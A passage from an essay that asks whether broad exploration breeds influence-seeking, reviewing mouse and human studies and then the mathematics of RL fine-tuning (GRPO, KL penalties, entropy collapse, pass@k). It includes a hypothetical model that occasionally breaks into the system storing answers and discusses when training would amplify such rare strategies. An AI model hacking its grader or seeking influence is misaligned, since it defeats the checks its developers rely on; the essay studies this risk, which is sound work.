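A mouse may never correct a mistaken estimate of danger. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, reanalysed the behaviour of the same 26 mice and classed 12 as brave, 5 as intermediate and 9 as timid. In their model, a mouse learns by visiting the object, but it also imagines a predator that is more likely to notice the mouse the longer it stays. A brave mouse starts with a low estimate of the danger and readily revises it. It stays a little longer on each visit, nothing happens, and after about ten visits it treats the object as almost safe.

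A timid mouse starts with a high estimate of the danger and leaves quickly. It learns almost nothing from such short visits about what would happen if it stayed, so after ten visits its estimate has barely changed. The arena had no predator, but the timid mouse never stays long enough to find out. The diner is in the same position with a restaurant she wrongly believes is bad. Shen and Dayan add that their data often can't distinguish a strong expectation of danger from a general aversion to risk, either of which could have made a mouse timid.

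Such caution makes sense for an animal, because it can't learn from a mistake that kills it. A failed training rollout only gets a low score, so in this respect developers can let a language model explore much more widely than an animal can. If the model's rollouts are narrow, there must be a reason other than the risk of a fatal mistake.

The difference also makes it hard to say which kind of learner explores more. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) had eight mice cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any mouse it caught. They also trained an artificial agent in a simulation of the arena, where it gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for being caught. The mice succeeded 86 per cent of the time and the agent about 80 per cent. The mice visited 77 per cent of the arena and the agent 21.3 per cent.

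These figures mostly reflect the mice's fear, so they don't strongly support the view that animals explore more widely. About 70 per cent of the mice's paths followed the walls, which is a common sign of anxiety in animals, while the agent went almost straight to the goal. The figures also describe the agent after training, and it may have covered much more ground while it was learning. Han and colleagues then made the agent more cautious, partly by making bad encounters with the robot count 200 times as much. This was enough to widen the agent's routes without any bonus for novelty, and the share of ground it had in common with the mice rose from 20.9 to 86.1 per cent.

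Han and colleagues nevertheless argue that ordinary artificial agents "over-explore", meaning they take risks an animal wouldn't. So the same agent can explore too little by one measure and too much by another. For influence-seeking, the relevant measure is how many different strategies a learner tries, which is hard to infer from the share of an arena it visits or its willingness to risk capture.

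### Age and temperament

Exploration also varies within a species. In *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline*, Shan, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave eight young and eight aged mice 20 minutes with either a mouse they had never met or an unfamiliar object. The young mice explored both much more in the first minutes. By the end of a first session, the two groups explored at about the same low rate, so the old mice had lost interest in novelty specifically. Their dopamine neurons also fired less often, and Shan and colleagues conclude that this causes the decline in exploration. They note that human curiosity also falls with age, though retirement and isolation could explain some of that.

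The wide range of bonuses that Wittmann and colleagues measured shows that people also differ in how much they like novelty. If exploring widely creates a desire for influence, people who explore more should on average want more influence. Researchers could easily check this with questionnaires, but a positive result would have several possible explanations. For example, an energetic temperament could produce both the exploring and the desire for influence. Comparing people of different ages would be no better, because a person who learned at 25 that money is useful can still want it at 70, when she has stopped trying new things.

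### How people come to want influence

Exploration can lead to influence-seeking only if the learner comes across something like control or status, finds that it is rewarding, and applies the lesson to other goals. The labyrinth mice took the first two steps with water, which they found and learned was rewarding. They also learned the layout of the maze, which would have helped them find almost anything else they wanted there. Of all the mouse experiments, this comes closest to showing animals acquire something useful for many goals. But knowing a maze gives a mouse no power over other mice, and nothing suggests that the mice sought this knowledge because it would be useful.

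Some animals seem to value having options. In 1980, the psychologists Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden reported that pigeons preferred a choice of several keys to a single key, even though food came equally easily either way. Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado found a similar preference in people in 2011. Their participants liked a signal more when it meant they would get to choose than when it meant a computer would choose for them, even though choosing did not improve their winnings.

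These experiments measure a liking for choice, which is much weaker than a desire to control others. They also don't show where the liking comes from. A pigeon might have learned during its life that a second source of food is useful when the first runs out. Or evolution might have favoured pigeons that liked having a second source, in which case no pigeon would need to learn that it is useful.

Money is better evidence for learning, because it is too recent for people to have evolved a specific taste for coins. A token that reliably leads to food can become valuable in itself, as the tone did for the monkey that learned to expect juice. John Wolfe showed in the 1930s that chimpanzees would work for poker chips that they could exchange for grapes. Wolfe set up the exchange and trained the chimpanzees to use it, so they did not have to discover it by trying many things. A learner placed in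 a working economy may also need little exploration, because a few purchases could be enough to learn what money is for.

Status-seeking is a better example of an inherited drive. Chickens, wolves and many monkeys form dominance hierarchies without being told the benefits of rank. Such a drive could also direct exploration. In the experiment by Shan and colleagues, mice of both ages investigated a new mouse for six to seven times as long as a new object in the first minute. An animal with a strong interest in its own kind will discover social rewards sooner than one that explores everything equally.

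People also learn about status from each other. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that humans evolved to give respect to skilled people in return for the chance to learn from them. On this account, someone watching a respected hunter can learn both how to hunt and that good hunters get respect, without first trying many other occupations.

Trial and error, inheritance and observation can all contribute to the same ambition. For example, a child who enjoys attention might see her older brother get it by telling jokes, then try a few herself and keep the ones that work. Her enjoyment of attention may be inborn, but she got the idea of telling jokes from her brother and learned which jokes to tell by trial and error. If she had explored less, she would know fewer good jokes but want attention just as much.

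None of these studies isolates exploration as a cause of influence-seeking. To do so, researchers would need to vary how widely otherwise similar animals or people explored, while keeping their inherited drives and opportunities to observe others the same, and measure how much they wanted control or rank. The labyrinth and maze studies measure how exploration affects finding a route, and the studies of choice don't vary exploration. The first premise may still be true, since people surely learn some of the uses of money and position by trying things, but it is unknown how much of human ambition this explains.

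## Why RL fine-tuning samples near the pretrained model

Exploration is easier to study in language models than in people because developers publish many of their training algorithms. The argument assumes that RL fine-tuning strengthens only what the model samples, and that these samples stay close to what the pretrained model would produce. Both premises are roughly true, mostly for simple arithmetical reasons. But large training runs contain millions of rollouts, and a model can stay near its starting point on average while some rare behaviour becomes much more common.

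### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching language models mathematics, introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), now a standard algorithm for RL fine-tuning. For a single prompt, a training step goes as follows.

1. The algorithm picks a prompt, such as a maths problem.
2. The current model writes a group of rollouts, choosing each piece of text at random according to the probabilities it gives the options.
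3. A checker scores each rollout, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The algorithm turns each score into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than the rest of its group.
5. The algorithm adjusts the network so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

The advantage of rollout *i* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

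A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds once. The average score is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The successful rollout has an advantage of (7/8) ÷ (√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65. Each failure has an advantage of −1/√7, or about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the one success has as much weight as the seven failures combined.

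*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong scores, the whole update pushes the network away from the average failure and towards the average success, with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the group's scores. The strength is 0.33 in the example. It would be 0.5 if four of the eight rollouts had succeeded, and 0 if all eight had received the same score.

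When the checker looks only at the final answer, every piece of text in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the successful attempt happened to open with a joke, the joke also gets an advantage of 2.65. But jokes will appear in failed attempts too, so over many groups the effects on joking should roughly cancel unless joking helps the model find the answer.

### Behaviour that no rollout contains

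The update sums one term for each rollout in the group. A behaviour that appears in none of the rollouts therefore gets no direct reinforcement, even if it would have earned a perfect score.

The probability of a behaviour that is never sampled can still change indirectly, because all behaviour depends on the same parameters and probabilities have to add up to 1. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out a simple case in which training directly adjusts only one option. The other options then gain or lose in proportion to the probability they already had. If a failed method drops from 50 to 40 per cent, every alternative becomes a fifth more likely. A one-in-a-million alternative rises only to 1.2 in a million, so penalizing failures in this way does little to make rare alternatives show up in samples.

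If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so training neither reinforces nor penalizes any of them. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* rollouts in a group get the same result is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight, nearly always because every attempt fails.

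Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 maths problems with known success rates for one language model. On average, the model would learn nothing from 44 per cent of groups of eight attempts, and from 17 per cent of groups of 64. For 4 per cent of the problems, all 64 recorded attempts failed. These figures are for a fixed model, and the share of wasted groups would change as a model learned.

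### How many rollouts discovery takes

A behaviour that is unlikely to appear in any one group may still appear somewhere in a training run. For a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) per rollout, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, gives these chances:

| Rollouts | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
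| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Some real training runs fall towards the bottom of this table. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and a behaviour a hundred times rarer would have had about a 5 per cent chance. Whether limited sampling prevents discovery therefore depends on how rare the behaviour is, and probabilities this small are very hard to estimate.

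The total of 5.3 million also combines rollouts from many problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero attempted a problem 16 times whenever it came up, and training went through the problem set 1.6 times. A trick that works on only one problem therefore had 16 or 32 chances to appear, whereas a broad strategy could appear in any rollout that gives the model an opportunity to use it. This counts against the argument that training is unlikely to discover broad influence-seeking. In this run, though, such opportunities would have been rare, because a model doing maths has little to gain from money or credentials.

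Sampling a behaviour once also doesn't guarantee that training will make good use of it. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained small language models on a single maths problem at a time. This usually improved their scores on other problems, sometimes dramatically. But when a model initially solved the training problem less than 5 per cent of the time, its scores on other problems could fall sharply.

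The table assumes a fixed probability, but training can raise or lower it, depending partly on what holds the model near its starting point.

### A penalty for moving away

Developers can discourage a model from moving far by adding a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one policy differs from another. They compute it from the ratio of a text's probability under the trained model to its probability under a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before RL fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the texts that the trained model might write, and it is zero if the two models are identical.

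With the penalty, training aims to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the policy that does this best:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response, *r* is its reward, and π_ref is the reference model's policy. *Z(x)* scales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The best policy is the reference policy with more weight on higher-reward responses.

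Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the reference model and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. If β is 0.1, the behaviour's weight grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, its probability under the best policy is about 2 per cent.

The KL penalty keeps the best policy from showing the behaviour more often. A model that always showed it would have a KL divergence of ln(10⁶), or about 13.8, and would incur a penalty of 1.38 for a reward of 1. If β were 0.05, that penalty would be only 0.69, and the best policy would show the behaviour 99.8 per cent of the time. If β were 0.2, the best policy would show it about 0.015 per cent of the time.

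So even with a fairly strong penalty, the best policy can make a rare behaviour thousands of times more common. But the formula assumes that training takes every possible response into account, when in practice it uses only the sampled rollouts. In a run of 100,000 rollouts, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the behaviour never appears. If it never appears, every rollout scores 0, and the policy that looks best on this evidence is the reference model itself.

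In practice, the penalty may not keep a model close to where it started. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with this penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged large changes within each interval, but changes could still add up across intervals.

### Staying close without a penalty

Many recent training recipes leave out the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools for mathematics. Wang, Xie and colleagues also omit it and cite three earlier projects that did the same. The penalty was partly meant to stop models from exploiting a learned grader's mistakes, which is less of a concern when a program checks the answers. Without it, developers also don't have to run a second model during training. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, omits the penalty for another reason. Its developers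 thought that a model learning to reason at length would have to move far from its starting point anyway, so restraining it made little sense.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that even without a KL penalty, RL fine-tuning moved models less from their starting point than *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They used both methods to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with GRPO and right-or-wrong scores for the RL fine-tuning. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, the RL-trained model had moved less and kept more of its other abilities.

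Shenfeld and colleagues considered two explanations, that RL fine-tuning learns from the model's own attempts and that it learns from wrong answers. They compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two used the model's own attempts and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts kept it closer to its starting point than the other two did, so the explanation seems to be learning from its own attempts, or on-policy sampling.

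Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem with algebra 60 per cent of the time and with a diagram 10 per cent of the time. One time in a million it breaks into the system that stores the answers, and otherwise it fails. All three methods earn full marks. If RL removes the failures and leaves the successes in their original proportions, the model will use algebra 86 per cent of the time, use a diagram 14 per cent of the time, and break in about 1.4 times in a million. Supervised fine-tuning on a set of diagram solutions would instead raise the use of diagrams from 10 per cent towards 100.

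Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that this type of reinforcement learning ends at the policy closest to the starting model among those that always succeed. In the example, that policy keeps the original proportions. The theorem assumes right-or-wrong scores and a set of possible policies with a convenient mathematical shape, which the set of policies a real neural network can represent may not have.

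This result supports the argument's third premise for strategies that compete with easier ways of getting the same score. A model that can earn full marks with algebra gets no extra reward for breaking in. The result is little reassurance when the rare strategy is the only one that works, because every policy that always succeeds then uses it, including the one closest to the pretrained model. In that case, the main obstacle to learning the strategy is that the model may never sample it.

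A rare behaviour can also become much more common while the KL divergence stays small. If its probability rises ten-thousand-fold, from one in a million to 1 per cent, and everything else keeps its proportions, the divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 13.8 for a model that always shows the behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues studied how much models forget, not whether they pick up rare strategies, and they say nobody knows whether their result holds for the largest models.

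RL fine-tuning need not start from a model close to the pretrained one, because developers often do supervised fine-tuning first. *Behavior Injection* proposes adding examples of exploratory behaviour at that stage, and reports that models then gain more from RL fine-tuning. Human or machine demonstrations can therefore make a behaviour common enough to sample even if the pretrained model almost never produced it. The same presumably applies to unwanted behaviour that developers included in the demonstrations by accident.

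### How sampling narrows during training

Even if a model stays close to its starting point, it may become less varied. Researchers measure variety with *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and low when it concentrates on a few:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the options for the next piece of text. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17.

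Entropy often falls steeply in RL fine-tuning, a problem known as *entropy collapse*. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to RL fine-tuning, Verma (2026) recalls a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) concludes that the main cause is reinforcing text with positive advantages.

But reinforcement doesn't always reduce entropy. Wang, Xie and colleagues show that making an option more probable lowers entropy if its probability is already above e^(−*H*), and raises entropy if it is below that. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy *H* is 0.80, so the threshold is about 0.45. Rewarding the first option concentrates the model's choices further, while rewarding either of the others spreads them out. Penalizing an option has the opposite effect. The threshold is slightly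 different for a full GRPO step, but the conclusion here is the same.

If rewards were unrelated to an option's probability, these effects would cancel on average. Entropy falls when the more probable options also tend to succeed, as one would expect of a model that is already fairly good at its task. Each success with a probable method makes that method more common, so the next group of rollouts contains fewer alternatives.

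GRPO can add to the problem because developers often cap, as a safeguard, how much one batch of rollouts can change the probability of a piece of text, for example at 20 per cent of its current value. A piece with a probability of 1 per cent can then rise only to 1.2 per cent. The cap doesn't restrict increases for a piece at 90 per cent, since its probability can't go above 100 per cent anyway. DAPO raises the cap on increases, so the probability of unlikely text can rise further in each batch.

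Wang, Xie and colleagues tested their analysis by training on only some of the text in each batch. Entropy fell when they kept only the rewarded text that should lower it, and rose when they kept only the rewarded text that should raise it. When they instead ignored the text with the most extreme effects, entropy fell less than with ordinary GRPO, and one model solved 17 of 30 competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 15 after ordinary GRPO. That difference is small, but they found gains on other problem sets too. Ordinary GRPO also left more problems that the model always solved or always failed, and the model learns nothing from groups of rollouts for such problems.

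When a model's outputs become less varied during training, it can become much less likely to discover a rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour starts with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout, and this chance halves after every 100,000 rollouts. The expected number of appearances is 0.1 in the first 100,000 rollouts, 0.05 in the next 100,000, and so on, which adds up to 0.2 however long training continues. The chance that the behaviour ever appears is therefore about 18 per cent. If its probability stayed fixed, it would almost certainly appear within ten million rollouts. Training can also make discovery more likely, for example if learning other things made the behaviour ten times as likely early on, which would give it a 63 per cent chance of appearing within 100,000 rollouts.

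A fall in entropy is only indirect evidence that rare strategies are disappearing. Entropy measures variety in the next piece of text, but a model can phrase the same plan in many ways or use similar words for very different plans. Researchers also disagree about whether higher entropy makes models perform better, and Hu and colleagues cite studies on both sides. To study the separate question of how much training widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem.

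### GRPO compared with a novelty bonus

The diner with a novelty bonus and a model in GRPO training differ at each stage of learning.

The first difference is that the diner favours places she has rarely visited, while nothing in GRPO makes a method more likely because the model has seldom tried it. Developers can add random exploration by raising the sampling *temperature*, which makes the probabilities of the options more even. With two options, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases a probability of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. But this makes both good ideas and nonsense more likely. In a later stage of training, DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher settings produced incoherent text. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it.

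The diner and the language model also differ in what they learn from an ordinary result. In the version of the theory that treats novelty as reward, a new restaurant gives the diner a positive prediction error even if the food is exactly as good as she expected. A rollout that tries a new method gets no credit for novelty. If it fails along with the other seven in its group, its advantage is zero. If the scoring gave that rollout alone even a small bonus for the new method, its advantage would be 2.65, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus.

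The diner and GRPO also differ in how they respond to failure. The diner compares each dinner with what she expected, so a few bad meals at her favourite restaurant will lower her estimate of it and may send her elsewhere. GRPO compares rollouts only with others in the same group. When all of them fail, their rewards and the average are all zero, so the failures don't make the model's usual method less probable. An older algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), is more like the diner. It trains a second network to predict reward, much as *V(s)* does in the dopamine formula, so an unexpected run of failures can make the usual method less probable. *DeepSeekMath* replaced this second network with the group average to save memory and computation.

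The diner stops exploring a restaurant once she knows roughly how good it is, but a model's sampling can narrow before the model has learned anything about the alternatives, simply because its usual methods keep succeeding.

It would be hard to give a language model the diner's bonus directly. Hu and colleagues compare RL fine-tuning to a gambler choosing among slot machines, with each possible response as a separate machine. Many strategies for the gambler begin by playing every machine once. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10⁵⁰ possible responses that are ten pieces long, which is too many to try each one, and almost every long response it writes is new in a trivial sense. A useful bonus would have to reward responses that are new in a way that matters, such as those with a new method of proof rather than a new choice of words.

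A bonus would not necessarily lead to the rarest strategies either. The diner's bonus was too small to get her to try a restaurant she rated very low. With enough rollouts, a language model may sample a strategy that a learner like her would never try.

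## How far training moves beyond the pretrained model

If RL fine-tuning strengthens only what a model already samples, the trained model should solve few problems that the pretrained model could never solve. Researchers have tested this by giving both models hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems. In most of these experiments, training makes correct answers much more frequent, but the trained model solves few new problems and fails on some that the pretrained model can solve. The exceptions mostly involve longer training or tasks that are rare in the pretraining data.

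### Counting the best of many attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the same formula as for the chance that a rare behaviour appears at least once in a training run. Researchers then average this probability over the problems in a test.

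The average can rise for small *k* and fall for large *k*. Suppose a test has two problems. The pretrained model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts, but the second only once in 10,000.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Pretrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
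| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt. With many attempts, the pretrained model almost always solves the first problem too, so the comparison depends on the second problem, which the trained model has nearly lost the ability to solve. The pretrained model overtakes the trained one at about seven attempts.

In practice, researchers don't know *p*. They sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how likely it is that a random selection of *k* answers includes at least one of them:

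pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If one of four answers is correct and *k* is 2, three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct one, so pass@2 is 0.5.

### The crossover

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in real models. They used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, along with Meta's Llama 3.1. For mathematics, they compared pretrained models with versions that other developers had trained directly from them by RL, mostly using GRPO and rewarding only correct answers. The six test sets ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics.

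The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when each was given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one set of problems, the largest pretrained model solved about 9 per cent more within 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and visual mathematics, where the starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

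They also ran GRPO themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it as training went on. These are its results on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, while the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about five points. Most of this small loss came late in training, when single-attempt accuracy was barely improving. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't seem to be specific to GRPO.

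Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a math competition, a pretrained model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the pretrained model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number. To test this, the researchers read the answers to the hardest school-arithmetic problems that each model had solved. The pretrained model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the coding results, since a program has to pass a series of tests.

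Pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. It did so for a model trained by *distillation*, which means learning to imitate a stronger model's answers. That model beat the pretrained one at every *k*. RL fine-tuning didn't widen the range in these experiments.

### Solutions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues gave models many more attempts, up to 8,192 per math problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They counted the problems that both the starting and trained versions of a model solved, those that only the trained version solved (gained), and those that only the starting version solved (lost).

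| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more solvable problems than it gained, but both numbers are small compared with the number it kept. The first model kept 93 per cent of the problems its starting version could solve, and newly solvable problems made up 2 per cent of the problems it could solve after training.

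Some of the gains and losses must be due to luck. Suppose two equally good models each solve a problem on average once in 8,192 attempts. Each has a 63 per cent chance of solving it within 8,192 attempts, so the problem has a 23 per cent chance of counting as a gain and the same chance of counting as a loss. Such luck should produce about as many gains as losses. It could easily account for the last row of the table but not for the first.

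The counts also don't distinguish between different correct solutions to the same problem. If training taught a model a new proof of something it could already prove, the problem would stay in the first column. This matters for influence-seeking because it might replace a harmless way of getting the same result.

To find out whether RL itself causes the losses, Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same mathematics data with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO, the GRPO variant. On a set of 272 problems, the supervised version gained 28 and lost 18, while the RL version gained 12 and lost 34. RL gained slightly more than it lost on two 30-problem competitions, but supervised fine-tuning generally did better when the models had many attempts. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning moves a model further from its starting point. Moving a model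 further can destroy more of its old abilities but also bring in more from outside.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that a crossover on a graph is established only if the trained model's lead at a small number of attempts and the pretrained model's lead at a larger number are both statistically significant. It also warns about tight limits on answer length, which cut off more of the pretrained model's attempts because pretrained models tend to ramble. This can hide a crossover by lowering the pretrained model's success rate over many attempts, or create a false one by lowering its success rate on a single attempt.

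Some reported crossovers are very small. Verma compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after RL and concluded that RL "does not expand" what a model can do. The trained model was ahead at 1, 4 and 16 attempts, but at 64 attempts it scored 0.633 and the pretrained model scored 0.667. Those scores would correspond to solving 19 and 20 problems out of 30.

### One format out of several

Another weakness of most of these studies is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data the models were pretrained on. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by pretraining their own small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data. They included solved mathematics problems in up to three recognisable formats (two kinds of computer program and ordinary prose). Then they trained the models with RL on school-arithmetic problems and tracked which format the models used.

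The models almost always converged on one format and largely abandoned the rest, often within a single pass through the training problems. Their accuracy also rose most during this shift. In one case, training amplified a format that the model already used, but not its most common one. This small model began by writing 62 per cent of its solutions in one program format and 28 per cent in the other, and ended up writing almost entirely in the second, which was more accurate.

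Training also did not always pick the most accurate format. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first program format in pretraining, the model started with similar proportions but converged on that format, even though it was less accurate, and finished with a lower score. A larger model, pretrained on all three formats, converged on prose, which had been its rarest format at the start and less accurate than one of the program formats.

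A minority behaviour can take over quickly if it appears often enough to earn rewards. These results count against a simple reading of the argument's third premise, that rare behaviour stays rare because training favours whatever is common. However, Zhao and colleagues studied formats that the models had seen in millions of examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a behaviour that turns up once in a million rollouts.

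Format is also a fairly superficial aspect of behaviour. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looked for similar narrowing in the structure of mathematical reasoning. After RL, models solved problems in a few recurring ways rather than just one.

Zhao and colleagues preserved some variety by making the KL penalty ten times as strong. The model then kept some of its prose solutions and reached about the same single-attempt accuracy, and its pass@64 score no longer fell. But Yue and colleagues found that adding a weak KL penalty made pass@128 much worse. So it is unclear whether holding a model near its starting point reliably preserves its rarer solutions.

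### Evidence that training can add abilities

The best-known evidence that training can move beyond the pretrained model is ProRL (2025), from the chip company Nvidia. Its developers suspected that earlier RL runs had been too short and too focused on mathematics, which pretrained models already knew well. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. They used GRPO with several measures to keep the model's samples varied, including a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced with a newer one. The trained model outperformed its starting version at large *k* on some tasks, including some where the starting version failed on every attempt. One of these was boxnet, a planning puzzle that the developers had left out of training.

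The same line of models lost more problems than it gained in the first row of Wu and colleagues' table. Some of ProRL's developers, including its lead author, Mingjie Liu, also co-authored that study, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival teams.

Part of the explanation is how strictly the researchers graded answers. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often failed to put its answers in the form that the puzzle software required, such as a list in a particular computer notation for boxnet. ProRL's training taught the model these conventions, so strict grading exaggerated how much better it had become at solving the puzzles. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and accepted equivalent answers, ProRL's gains looked smaller than its developers had reported, but the trained model still did better on boxnet and a few other puzzles when the models were given many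 attempts.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar mixture of effects. Short training mostly taught a model to format its answers. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30 to 41 per cent, which the researchers describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They also examined 29 school-arithmetic problems that a model, always giving its most probable answer, got right only after RL. The pretrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. RL had made existing solutions more reliable, at least for these easy problems.

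Higher reliability can still help with problems outside the training set. After training on school arithmetic, all five larger models in one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons improved on a harder set of problems, one of them from 33 to 44 per cent. On recent AIME competitions, single-attempt accuracy hardly changed but pass@64 rose, whereas on the easier problems pass@64 fell towards the end of training.

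How much pretraining had already taught the model seems to explain many of these differences. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that controlled both what a model saw in pretraining and how hard its RL tasks were. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On familiar tasks, the pretrained model already solved nearly everything within 128 attempts, so there was little left to gain. On problems far beyond the model's ability, RL had no successes to reinforce.

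*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides similar evidence. When RL followed supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, it improved pass@1 but slightly reduced pass@32. When RL started directly from a partly pretrained model, both scores rose. The paper suggests that supervised fine-tuning had already shown the model correct solutions, so RL could do little except make them more frequent.

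It is less clear how these findings carry over to large models. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a run that applied RL directly to a pretrained trillion-parameter model. Its pass@1024 score rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. The developers conclude that RL first expands what a model can solve and then only makes it more reliable. But they also describe the early gains as bringing out patterns that were "dormant" after pretraining, and some of the early rise could come from learning to format answers. The run is still evidence that a crossover is not inevitable, in a model more than 30 times as large as any Yue and colleagues tested.

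Training that moves a model in stages is the most important case for the argument from limited exploration. A model learns nothing directly from problems it never solves, but *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that what it learns from tasks it sometimes solves may transfer to harder ones it previously couldn't. Suppose a model solves easy puzzles 20 per cent of the time, medium ones once in 1,000 attempts, and hard ones once in 10 million. Training on easy puzzles might raise its success on medium ones to 5 per cent, and training on those might do the same for hard ones. Training on the hard puzzles from the start would have failed in most runs, but each stage relies only on solutions that the current model has a fair chance of producing.

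### Why rare solutions disappear

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; presented at a 2026 workshop) offers an explanation for why encouraging exploration improves pass@k even if RL mostly reweights solutions that a model already has. The explanation is based on *Markov chains*, which are processes that move from one state to the next with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

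In their model, each state is a step in an argument, such as an equation. Pretraining determines which steps can follow which, and how likely each one is. A step is easy if the language model takes it with high probability and hard if it rarely does. A solution is hard if it includes at least one hard step. RL then changes the probabilities but doesn't add new steps.

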